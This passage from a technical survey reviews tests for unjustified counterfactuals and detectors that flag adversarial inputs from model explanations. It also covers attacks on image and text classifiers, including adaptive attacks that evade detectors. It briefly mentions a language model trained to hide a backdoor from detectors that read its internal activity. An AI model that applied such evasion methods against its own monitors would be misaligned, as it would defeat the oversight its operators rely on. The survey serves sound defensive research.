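*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test for this. A counterfactual e is *justified* if an unbroken path of points with the same class links it to a training case a that the classifier gets right. Formally, there must be a continuous function h from [0, 1] to the input space with h(0) = a, h(1) = e and κ(h(t)) = κ(e) for every t, where κ(x) is the class of x.

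Nobody can query every point on a path, so the test accepts a chain of points that all have the same class, with each step shorter than a set length. To test the surroundings of an input x:

1. Find the nearest training case that the classifier correctly puts in the other class. Its distance from x sets the radius of a ball around x.
2. Draw many points evenly from the ball, query the classifier and keep the points in the other class.
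3. Link every pair of these points, including the training case, that are closer together than the step length. For this length, use the largest distance from any sampled point to its nearest neighbour.
4. Count the points that have a chain to the training case as justified.
5. For the remaining groups, draw more points in the layer that reaches out to the next correctly classified training case of that class, and look for links again. Continue outwards until each group reaches a training case or stops growing.

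Any group that never reaches a training case is unjustified. The method then reports the share of the other-class points from step 2 that belong to unjustified groups.

Suppose the model follows the income rule, except that it also rejects applicants with incomes from 38.2 to 38.6 thousand and 6 to 7 years of employment, a small pocket where it had no training cases. For the applicant with an income of 38 thousand and 6 years of employment, this pocket is 0.2 away in the original units, while the ordinary boundary is 0.894 away.

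If the nearest correctly rejected training case has an income of 36.5 and 6 years of employment, the ball has a radius of 1.5 and contains the whole pocket and part of the ordinary rejected region. Points in the ordinary region link to the training case, but points in the pocket don't, because accepted points surround it. The pocket's points, about 28% of the rejected points in the ball, are therefore unjustified.

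The robustness radius here is 0.2, but the nearest justified rejection is 0.894 away. An insurer that compared the two distances would see that the decision is fragile mainly because of the pocket. The pocket also creates a strange incentive, because someone who earns 38.4 thousand and has 6 years of employment could get accepted by declaring a lower income.

### How common unjustified points are

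Laugel and colleagues ran the test on four datasets, using random forests with 200 trees and, for the Boston housing data, also a support vector classifier (SVC), which usually has smoother boundaries. They then checked counterfactuals from three methods for only the riskiest inputs, those with at least 25% unjustified points nearby. HCLS searches within a distance limit for a point that the model assigns to the other class with high confidence, Growing Spheres searches for the closest point in the other class, and LORE is designed to change few features.

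The table's second column gives the share of inputs with any unjustified points nearby. The last three columns give, for the riskiest inputs, the share of counterfactuals that were justified.

| Data | Inputs with unjustified points | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, SVC | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
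| Boston, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Reoffending | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

An input can count in the second column because of one tiny pocket of unjustified points near it. On average, 7% of the other-class points near a half-moons input were unjustified, compared with 16% for the Boston random forest and 27% for the reoffending data.

For the riskiest inputs, picking one of the other-class points in the ball at random would give a justified counterfactual at most 75% of the time. All three methods did better than that on the Boston and reoffending data. None did on the iris data, and Growing Spheres didn't on the half-moons either.

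HCLS and LORE can avoid pockets because they do not require the closest point. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, a follow-up study, also finds that making explanations less local reduces the problem. This is a poor solution for a defence, because a search that skips nearby pockets can also miss the smallest falsehood in the input that would have fooled the model.

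A high score doesn't rule out an artefact either. Laugel notes in the thesis that a classifier can be very confident in a region with no justification.

### Limits of the test

The test needs the training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have. It also needs correct labels, which a lender mostly has only for people it accepted. If the model rejects an isolated group that the lender has never lent to, the test would classify those rejections as unjustified, even if they are sensible.

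Laugel and colleagues designed the test for data with few features. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 points evenly from a ball of radius 1. The expected number within distance t of any given point is at most about 10,000 × t^d, where d is the number of features. To expect one neighbour, t has to be at least 0.01 with 2 features and at least 0.63 with 20, the number in German Credit. The test's step length is the largest nearest-neighbour distance, so it would usually be longer than t. A chain with steps that long could jump over a wide band of accepted points and make a pocket look connected.

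A justified counterfactual can still be absurd. With logistic regression, even one with a negative income passes the test, because the model's flat boundary leaves no pockets. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures closeness to the data separately. It divides the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training case of its class by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. In one iris example, a counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82, about as close as ordinary data, while one from HCLS scored 12.98.

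*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) scores counterfactuals for closeness and connection after generating them, while *CARE* (2021) optimises for both during the search. These methods can give an applicant more sensible advice. An insurer that wants to know why a decision is fragile should also run an unrestricted search, because a big difference between the two results is a sign of an artefact.

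### Adversarial images pass the test

Laugel and colleagues suspected in 2019 that adversarial examples would count as justified. Laugel's thesis tested this a year later with a neural network that classified 99% of handwritten digits correctly. An attack slightly altered 1,000 images so that the network labelled each one as the wrong digit. The full test was impractical with so many pixels, so Laugel drew a straight line from each altered image to the nearest correctly classified training image of that wrong digit, and queried the network at 10,000 points along the line.

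On each of the 1,000 lines, every point had the same class, so the altered images were justified. Laugel concluded that the test can't detect adversarial examples. The experiment was preliminary and used only one attack and one dataset.

Other studies of image networks support the result. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) tried to connect pairs of points in the same class and always found a path that stayed within the class. Between two ordinary images, a straight line nearly always stayed within the class. Gu (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, also found such paths in every case studied. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) shows a path between two images of a 5 that passes through an altered image of a 4. The network confidently classifies every image on the path as a 5.

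So the suspicion was largely right for image networks, and the existence of a path does little to separate genuine images from altered ones. The shape of the path may be more useful. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) find in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that paths between inputs with similar predictions are usually almost straight in trained networks, and report that analysing such paths could help detect adversarial examples.

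Despite these results, the test can still be useful for credit models, because random forests create isolated pockets and the test can find them. But it can't detect a false age, because it gives the same result for two identical forms even if one is true and the other is false.

### Repairing an artefact

The learning algorithm strongly affects the risk, as the follow-up study also found. On the Boston data, 29% of inputs had unjustified points nearby with the SVC, compared with 63% with the random forest. Logistic regression avoids pockets, but its flat boundary may fit the data worse, which could create more errors than it removes.

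Developers can also change the training data. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) suggests that image classifiers form arbitrary "bridges" through uncertain regions that connect separate examples of the same class, and that adversarial examples lie on these bridges. Removing training images that simple classifiers consistently misclassified made the tested networks more accurate under attack but slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

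It may be impossible to remove some of a model's fragility without making it less accurate. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that image networks are most vulnerable to changes along the directions in input space that they use to classify. A credit model that relies on income will likewise be sensitive to false incomes, and making it ignore income would make it worse at judging honest applicants.

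A lender should be especially careful about removing difficult records. Some will contain mistakes, but others will describe honest people whose cases were borderline, and removing those leaves less data for setting the model's decision boundary.

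## Detecting a manipulated input from the model's explanation of it

Renard and colleagues rely on the applicant's documents to establish whether a declared fact is false. Other researchers have built software that tries to detect manipulated inputs from the model's explanations alone. They worked almost entirely with images, which they could alter themselves, so they knew which ones a detector should flag.

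Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, define such a detector as a function of two things, the input and an explanation of the classifier's answer. Two numbers describe its performance:

- The *detection rate* is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine inputs that it flags.

Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A more sensitive threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), which here measures how well the score ranks manipulated inputs above genuine ones. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false alarm rates a company would accept.

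### The shared hypothesis

These detectors assume that the explanation for a manipulated input's classification will look wrong. When a classifier correctly labels a photograph "dog", the pixels that influence it most should mostly lie on the dog. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a car so that the classifier labels it "dog", the most influential pixels cannot lie on a dog, because the photograph does not contain one.

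Wang and colleagues give a second argument, based on the overlap between the features that explanations highlight and those that attacks change. In one test, they took altered images that had all fooled a classifier and set to zero the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients. Only 64% to 67% still fooled it, depending on the attack.

Most of the experiments use a few standard attacks. FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. PGD, also called BIM, repeats this in smaller steps. JSMA changes only a few pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class with a chosen level of confidence.

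### Comparing the explanation with the predicted class

The detector that Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, built uses three networks:

1. The classifier predicts a class for the image.
2. An attention network produces a mask that marks the most important pixels. It learned to do this from tests that corrupted pixels with noise and measured how much the classifier's error grew.
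3. A third network, trained only on masks, predicts a class from the mask.

If the two predicted classes differ, the detector raises an alarm. This works only if an attack that changes the classifier's answer leaves the mask largely unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the mask kept its original class for 86% of the images altered with FGSM, 88% with JSMA and 99.7% with Carlini–Wagner.

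The detector caught 88%, 96% and 86% of the images from these three attacks, but it also flagged 39% of the genuine ones. The third network was the weak part, since it predicted the right class for only 60% of genuine masks, while the classifier labelled 82% of the images correctly. At that false alarm rate, the detector would flag about 378 of the 980 honest applicants in the earlier calculation.

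When Nguyen and colleagues removed the images whose masks the third network had misclassified, detection rose to 100% with no false alarms. Nobody could do this filtering in practice, because it requires knowing the correct class of every image. It also removes most of the possible false alarms in advance, since the two networks can then disagree about a genuine image only if the classifier is wrong. A person can judge whether a mask's outline fits the predicted class, so the reason for an alarm is fairly easy to understand. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also tries to change the mask.

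Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, used a picture instead of a mask as the explanation. Their classifier compares parts of the image with a set of *codewords*. Each codeword represents a typical example of a class and has its own computer-generated picture. The best-matching codewords determine the predicted class. The detector uses a separate network to measure how similar the best match's picture is to the input. If an attacker has made the classifier call a car a cat, the best match should be a picture of a cat, which will look different from the input.

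Of the detectors in this section, this one raises the alarms that are easiest to interpret, because a person can compare the same two pictures side by side. Nakka and Salzmann tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, with FGSM, two versions of BIM, and Carlini–Wagner. When they trained the detector only on attacks that had succeeded, its AUROC was at least 0.96 in every case. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on the others, the lowest AUROC was 0.87, for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

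### A classifier trained on SHAP values

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP to score the neurons in the last layer before the output instead of the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image gets 640 SHAP values, which they call its signature. They trained a second network to tell the signatures of genuine images from those of altered ones.

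In Fidel and colleagues' main example, an attack makes the classifier label an image of a car as a cat. Genuine car images share five distinctive rows of values in their signatures. The altered image keeps two of these rows and gains part of a pattern typical of cats. The researchers speculate that the two remaining rows correspond to features that a small change can't disturb.

The detector's AUROC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It did about as well on attacks missing from its training data, with 0.965 and 0.973, which is good evidence that the signatures reflect something common to many attacks. But its alarms are hard to interpret, because they depend on hundreds of importance scores for unnamed neurons. Fidel and colleagues left attacks on the detector itself to future work.

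### The spread of leave-one-out scores

*Leave-one-out* scores come from a simpler method, which blanks one feature at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If f(x) is that probability and x₍ᵢ₎ is the input with feature i set to zero, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎).

If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, and blanking one pixel value lowers it to 0.88, that value scores 0.02. The method needs one extra query per feature, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 for a German Credit application.

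In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) noticed that these scores are usually more spread out for altered images. They measure the spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. This measure alone misses altered images that the classifier labels with high confidence, so ML-LOO also calculates the spread for neurons in the middle layers and combines all the spreads into one score with logistic regression.

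They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using six attacks. The table gives some of the results, including detection rates at three false alarm rates. ResNet and DenseNet are types of neural network.

| Attack and data | AUROC | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.999 | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
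| JSMA, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.981 | 46% | 82% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed confidence, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.840 | 25% | 42% | 59% |

A high AUROC can be misleading. In the CIFAR-100 row, the detector has an AUROC of 0.958 but catches only 7% of the altered images when false alarms are limited to 1%. When few inputs are manipulated, as in the earlier calculation about lying applicants, the detector's performance at low false alarm rates matters most.

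In the last row, the attacker varied the model's confidence in the wrong answer from image to image, and the detector had trained on attacks of the same kind. The detector did better than three rivals, whose AUROCs were all below 0.65, but it still missed three quarters of the altered images at a false alarm rate of 1%. The attacker can do this by changing a setting in a standard attack, without knowing anything about the detector.

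People can only partly understand why ML-LOO raises an alarm. They can look at a map of the pixel scores, but the alarm depends on how widely the scores vary in layers that are hard to interpret. The main experiments don't include an attacker who tries to keep this variation small.

ML-LOO and the SHAP detector rely on the explanation changing when someone alters the image, while Nguyen and colleagues' detector relies on the mask staying the same. Both assumptions held on CIFAR-10, probably because the masks come from a separate network that the attacks did not target, while the leave-one-out scores come directly from the classifier that the attacks fooled. Whether an explanation looks wrong therefore depends as much on the explanation method as on the input.

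### Two recent detectors

The methods above date from 2017 to 2020. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the detector itself readable instead of using the classifier's explanation. It calculates 51 statistics of an image and gives them to a small model, such as XGBoost. Nine describe how the image divides between coarse and fine detail, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how unusual the image is compared with a normal set.

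In tests where half the images were genuine, FeatureLens labelled 97.8% to 99.85% of images correctly when the attacks were of the type it had trained on. On other attacks, it labelled 86.2% to 99.6% correctly. An engineer can learn from an alarm that an image has, for example, an odd amount of medium-scale detail, but not which part of the image someone altered or what the classifier would have answered without the change.

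FeatureLens includes a proof that altered images are separable from genuine ones, but the proof does not show that a single detector works for all images. It first shows that altering an image changes the full set of statistics at least as much as it changes two of them, but this minimum is zero if the attacker keeps those two constant. It then finds a line that separates one genuine image from its altered version, which is possible for any two different points. The natural test would be an attacker who tries to keep the statistics constant, but the main experiments don't include one.

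Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, check whether trusted examples can account for the classifier's answer:

1. Make about 2,000 slightly different versions of the network by changing its weights a little at random.
2. Measure each version's error on the new input, treating the original network's answer as correct, and on a set of trusted inputs.
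3. Calculate how closely the errors on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted inputs.

A strong correlation suggests that the network processes the new input in the same way as some of the trusted ones. A weak correlation with all of them is a reason to flag the new input as possibly manipulated.

Keenan and colleagues designed this method mainly to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a network during training. They also tested it on adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a combination of strong attacks), 0.888 for Square and 0.880 for FGSM. Square is the only one of the four that relies on queries alone, as outside attackers usually must, so 0.888 is probably the best guide to performance against them.

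These four results come from a version of the method that analyses all the test images together, which helps because altered images tend to resemble each other. An insurer that decides on each application as it arrives would need the version that scores inputs one at a time, but Keenan and colleagues don't report that version's results on adversarial examples. The method also needs the network's weights, so an outside auditor with only query access couldn't use it. An alarm means that no trusted example accounts for the answer, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the input.

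Keenan and colleagues included one hard case, a language model trained to hide a backdoor from detectors that read its internal activity. Their method separated the triggered inputs perfectly. However, the model was trained against a different type of detector, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker who targets it directly.

### Attackers who know about the detector

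An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and takes it into account. An ordinary attack minimises two terms, the distance from the original input and the distance from the desired output. An adaptive attacker can add a third term, s(x′), which is small when the detector raises no alarm on the altered input x′. The attacker then searches for a single alteration that fools both the classifier and the detector.

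Nakka and Salzmann tried this on three datasets, choosing an s that keeps the altered image's codeword matches close to the original's. Their AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98, and they concluded that the detector withstands an attacker who knows the strategy.

I doubt that this attack was a real test of the detector. On CIFAR-10 the detector scored 0.975 against it, compared with 0.964 against the plain Carlini–Wagner attack, and an attacker who knows more should not do worse. The attack's goals also conflict, because it tries to change the classifier's answer while preserving the codeword matches that entirely determine that answer.

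Nakka and Salzmann next gave the attacker access to every part of the system. The attack first caused a misclassification, then adjusted the image until the detector's network scored it as similar to the picture of the wrong codeword. With the Carlini–Wagner method, the attack succeeded every time on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After they retrained the detector on such attacks, the success rate fell to 8% on MNIST and 27% on Fashion-MNIST. They did not report this experiment for CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

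Wang and colleagues combined five detectors using a random forest, partly because a forest has no gradients for an attacker to follow. They created images to fool one of the five at a time, and 26% to 45% of these also evaded the combined detector. Only about 10% of the images that evaded it also fooled the classifier, so they concluded that it is very hard to fool both. But they had designed the images to fool only the detectors, and an attack that targeted the classifier as well might do much better.

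The lack of gradients is weak protection. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph published an algorithm that can attack a random forest directly, the exact search for tree ensembles described above, four years before Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of none. Fidel and colleagues note that SHAP values are also hard to differentiate, which makes an adaptive attack harder to design. Attacks such as HopSkipJump don't need gradients because they use only the system's answers.

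Several explanation-based defences have failed against adaptive attackers, including the AmI detector, which Carlini tested in 2019, and the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2018. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors of other kinds and found that many missed altered images even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. They also concluded that the properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. A pattern found in every known attack may only reflect how people have written attacks so far, and an attacker who learns about it can try to avoid it.

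### What a robust detector would imply

As the first section described, Tramèr proved that a classifier robust within ε/2 can be turned into a system with a detector that is robust within ε. Tramèr also proved the converse, which is useful for checking claims about detectors.

A classifier and detector are together robust within distance ε of a genuine input x, with correct label y, if two conditions hold. First, the detector accepts x and the classifier labels it y. Second, for every altered version of x within ε, either the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it y.

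One can combine such a pair into a new classifier that never refuses an input. To classify an input z, it searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's answer for that point. If it finds none, it returns any class.

This new classifier is robust at x within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x to a point z no more than ε/2 away.

1. The search finds at least one accepted point, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it.
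2. Any accepted point that the search finds is within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x. By assumption, the original classifier labels it y.

The new classifier therefore returns y. To see why the distance halves, suppose x is at 10 on a number line and ε is 4, so the guarantee covers everything from 6 to 14. If the attacker moves the input to 8, the search runs from 6 to 10, finds the original point and stays inside the guarantee. If the attacker moves it to 7, the search runs from 5 to 9, so it misses the original point and may find a wrongly labelled point below 6.

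The new classifier would be far too slow to use. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by at most four steps, the search covers up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images. But the classifier's existence still matters for anyone who claims strong detection.

Suppose a research group reports that its detector raises false alarms on 5% of genuine images, that its classifier mislabels 7%, and that only 2% of images can be altered by up to 8 steps per value so that they evade the detector and are misclassified. These failures affect at most 14% of images, so the new classifier would be right about at least 86% of images under any alteration of up to 4 steps per value. If the best ordinary classifiers fall well short of that, the group has either made a breakthrough in robust classification, though with a slow classifier, or tested its detector against attacks that were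 too weak. The second is usually more likely. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors and found that most of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

The theorem applies only to claims about every possible alteration within a given distance. An AUROC of 0.98 against PGD can be accurate for that attack without implying anything about a robust classifier. The theorem shows that building a robust detector is about as hard as building a robust classifier if computing time is no obstacle, but it doesn't prove that a robust detector is impossible.

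### Information that the input does not contain

All the detectors in this section use only the submitted input, the model and stored examples. For loan applications, this limits them more fundamentally than any weakness in the experiments. If a truthful 46-year-old and a 47-year-old who writes 46 submit otherwise identical applications, they get the same answer and the same explanation, so a detector must flag both or neither.

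The shared hypothesis is also much less convincing for forms. Unlike an altered photograph, a form with a false age contains no trace of the true one, and age is an ordinary thing for a model to rely on when it assesses an applicant.

Tramèr's theorem covers only detectors that use the input alone, so it doesn't settle what a document check can achieve. The slow classifier in the theorem has to run the detector on every nearby point. A document check can't be run on these points, because an identity card belongs to a person and the nearby forms describe people who may not exist. But it can distinguish the two applicants who wrote 46, because their identity cards show different dates of birth.

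## Images and text: nearby adversarial inputs that people can read

A list of sensitive pixels gives people nothing to check, because no document can confirm a pixel's value the way an identity card can confirm an applicant's age. Text has a similar problem. Language models split words into fragments, and a fragment such as "ing" is not a fact that anyone could verify.

Images and text have a big advantage over forms because people can usually judge the right answer for themselves. A tester can therefore show the nearby input itself as evidence of an error, as long as people agree that nothing relevant has changed.

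### Small distances and visible differences

The nearest image with a different class usually looks the same as the original. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They made many images by adjusting random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They then estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. The estimate was about 3,060 for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

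The network's "cat" region therefore fills almost the whole input space. Nearly every photograph of a dog is very close to an image in that region that still looks like a dog.

Distance can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a large change to an image leaves the network's answer the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests such changes. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave every altered image its original label with almost full confidence, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered ones. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the network. Adversarial training did not prevent this. A large robustness radius is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on the same things as people.

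### Changes that people can name

The main remedy for images is to search only among changes that people can describe, such as a smile or a different hair colour. Most methods do this with a generative model trained on images. Some of these models turn a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, into a picture. A small change to the code can alter the expression on a face, while changing the pixels directly often produces only noise.

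Others are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images. To change a classifier's decision, a method adds noise to the original picture and then removes it gradually, pushing the result towards the other class at each step. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) limits these changes to the regions where the classifier's gradient is largest. For smiles, it starts from the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients and widens the region slightly.

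MaskDiME changed the classifier's decision about whether the person was smiling for every tested face in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and ran more than 30 times faster than DiME, the method it extends. It also changed every decision of a driving model that chooses between going forward and slowing down. In some of the resulting pictures, the traffic light changes colour, which a safety engineer can assess at a glance.

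*FiRe* (2026) describes an earlier method, ACE, which first looks for an adversarial change and then uses a diffusion model to make it more meaningful. A newer approach, flow matching, learns to move an image directly towards the chosen class. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reports that flow matching needs much less computation than diffusion models.

### From a cat to a nearby dog

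Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose *Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics* (PCG) in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. PCG searches among latent codes and measures distance with a separate, adversarially trained network, because such networks react less to changes that people can't see. The classifier it explains can be an ordinary one.

Suppose the classifier labels a picture "cat", and a tester wants to know what would make it say "dog":

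1. Convert the cat picture into a latent code, and do the same with any photograph of a dog.
2. Place a series of codes on the straight line between them. The generative model turns these into a gradual transition from cat to dog.
3. Keep both ends fixed and move the codes in between until the changes from each picture to the next are as small as possible overall.
4. Release the dog end. Keep the changes small, but also require the classifier to label the last picture "dog", and give this requirement more weight as the search continues.
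5. At intervals, find the pictures in the series that the classifier already labels "dog". Make the one closest to the original the new end, add codes to fill the gaps, and continue.

Step 3 minimises

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖².

Here g(zᵢ) is the picture made from code zᵢ, and hₖ is the output of layer k of the robust network. The weight wₖ stops large layers from dominating, and δt is 1 divided by the number of steps in the series. Step 4 adds λ times the classifier's error on the last picture, measured against the label "dog".

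Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other methods that search latent codes, testing them on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look. The semantic margin is positive if the result lies among real pictures of the new class.

| Method | Decisions changed | Pixel distance (l2) | LPIPS | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
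| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 1.49 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 1.45 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

REVISE penalises changes in pixel values. It changed the most decisions and stayed closest to the original in pixels, but it had the worst margin, meaning its pictures were least like the new class. A tester who looked only at the first two columns would still have chosen it.

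The semantic margin relies on robust features, as PCG does, so it probably favours PCG somewhat. PCG also has by far the best score on LPIPS, which doesn't rely on them. These scores come from networks, so a test in which people name what changed would be better evidence that the pictures are readable.

PCG also needs the classifier's gradients, so an outside auditor with only query access couldn't run it. It needs a suitable generative model too, and training one for the animal pictures took about 140 hours on an H100 GPU.

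### What a generative model can hide

A realistic picture depends on both the classifier and what the generative model has learned. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) built a diffusion model with a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young". A user switches one concept on or off, and the model changes the picture to match.

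Switching on "smiling" in CelebA photographs changed an outside classifier's prediction for 97.9% of them. A competing method without the concept layer reached 99.8%, but it changed the pixels more and sometimes gave people glowing teeth.

The results were very different when the task was to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The rival changed the classifier's answer for 74.8% of the pictures by adding unconvincing facial hair. The concept model changed it for only 1.3% and mostly left the women without beards.

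Oueslati and colleagues present this as respect for the patterns in the data. For a tester it is a serious weakness, because classifiers often make mistakes on rare combinations. If the generative model fails to draw a requested beard, a tester might conclude that a beard could not change the decision. A tester should check that the requested change is visible in the picture before looking at the classifier's answer.

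As with credit data, a search limited to realistic changes can miss a much smaller change that gets the same answer. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers also generally lack correct counterfactual pictures to compare their results with.

### Why changes that fool robust models look meaningful

PCG's measure of distance builds on an observation by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they found that the gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers match what people see much better than those of ordinary classifiers. Changes that fool these robust models also tend to show recognisable features of the new class, while changes that fool ordinary models look like noise.

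Tsipras and colleagues explain why with a simple model that has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time. Many weak features each vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1, around an average slightly on the correct class's side of zero. With 10,000 weak features, that average can be as close to zero as 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1.

A classifier that averages all the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 in the wrong direction reverses the signal, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs drops to 95%, but to fool it an attacker now has to change that feature by at least 1, half the distance between the two classes. In a photograph, this would be like redrawing an animal's ears.

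Real images don't separate so neatly into strong and weak features. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general explanation based on the directions that keep an image realistic. By the approximation from the first section, a small change u moves the model's score by about ∇f · u, where ∇f is the gradient. If random noise in unrealistic directions hardly affects the score, the gradient has only a small component in those directions, so it must point mostly along realistic ones. Following it therefore produces changes that people can recognise.

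They also found that gradients matched human perception best at intermediate levels of robustness. Training a model to ignore too much makes it ignore useful features too.

The early claims rested mostly on researchers looking at pictures, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out. Salvatore and colleagues have since run a test on 18 networks that is more demanding because the search starts from noise instead of a photograph. The most robust network, which classified 71% of images correctly under attack, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but its images of most other classes still looked like noise. A network that classified 43% correctly under attack produced nothing recognisable.

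The 2018 observation is therefore only partly true. Robust networks are still useful for guiding image generation, as in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026). That paper cites a finding that developers can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients at will without affecting its accuracy. A classifier's high accuracy is therefore no reason to trust an explanation based on its gradients.

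A change that people can see may justify a new label. For example, a robust classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" only when the animal has a dog's muzzle may be right to switch. An invisible change that switches the label proves that the classifier made a mistake, but testers can't learn from it what to fix. The most useful picture for a tester shows a visible change that should not affect the output, such as a smile that makes a model estimate a different age.

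### Rewording a sentence

Adding a single word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, so tests of text classifiers look for edits that keep the meaning but change the classifier's answer.

One common approach replaces words with synonyms. *destroR* (2025) describes how the best-known program, TextFooler, ranks the words by importance and replaces them with similar ones, as long as the new sentence also scores as similar to the original. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), TextFooler cut the accuracy of almost all the models it attacked to below 10% while changing less than 20% of the words. *Breaking BERT* also gives an example of a bad substitution, in which "expensive" becomes "cheap".

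Paraphrasing changes whole sentences. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, use translation into Portuguese or French and back to generate alternatives, and query the model with each one. They count a new sentence x′ as an adversary of x if

SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′),

where f is the model and SemEq is 1 if the sentences mean the same. If both conditions hold and the question has only one right answer, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. The tester can know this without knowing the right answer, but everything depends on SemEq.

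### Deciding whether the meaning is the same

Programs measure similarity of meaning poorly. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) substituted and deleted words in texts until the classifiers' outputs changed. On a fact-checking dataset, the altered texts for one classifier received an automatic score of 0.84 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. People who judged a sample, nearly all of it from this dataset and classifier, found that only 7% of the texts had kept their meaning, while 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense.

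Most of these apparent failures are therefore not evidence that the model failed, because a different answer may be correct once the text's meaning has changed. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the program used to suggest replacements was partly the cause. It chose words that fitted the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked at least ten people to rate each pair of sentences from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and accepted pairs with a median rating of 4 or more. They compared three ways of finding adversaries for inputs the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often each one succeeded.

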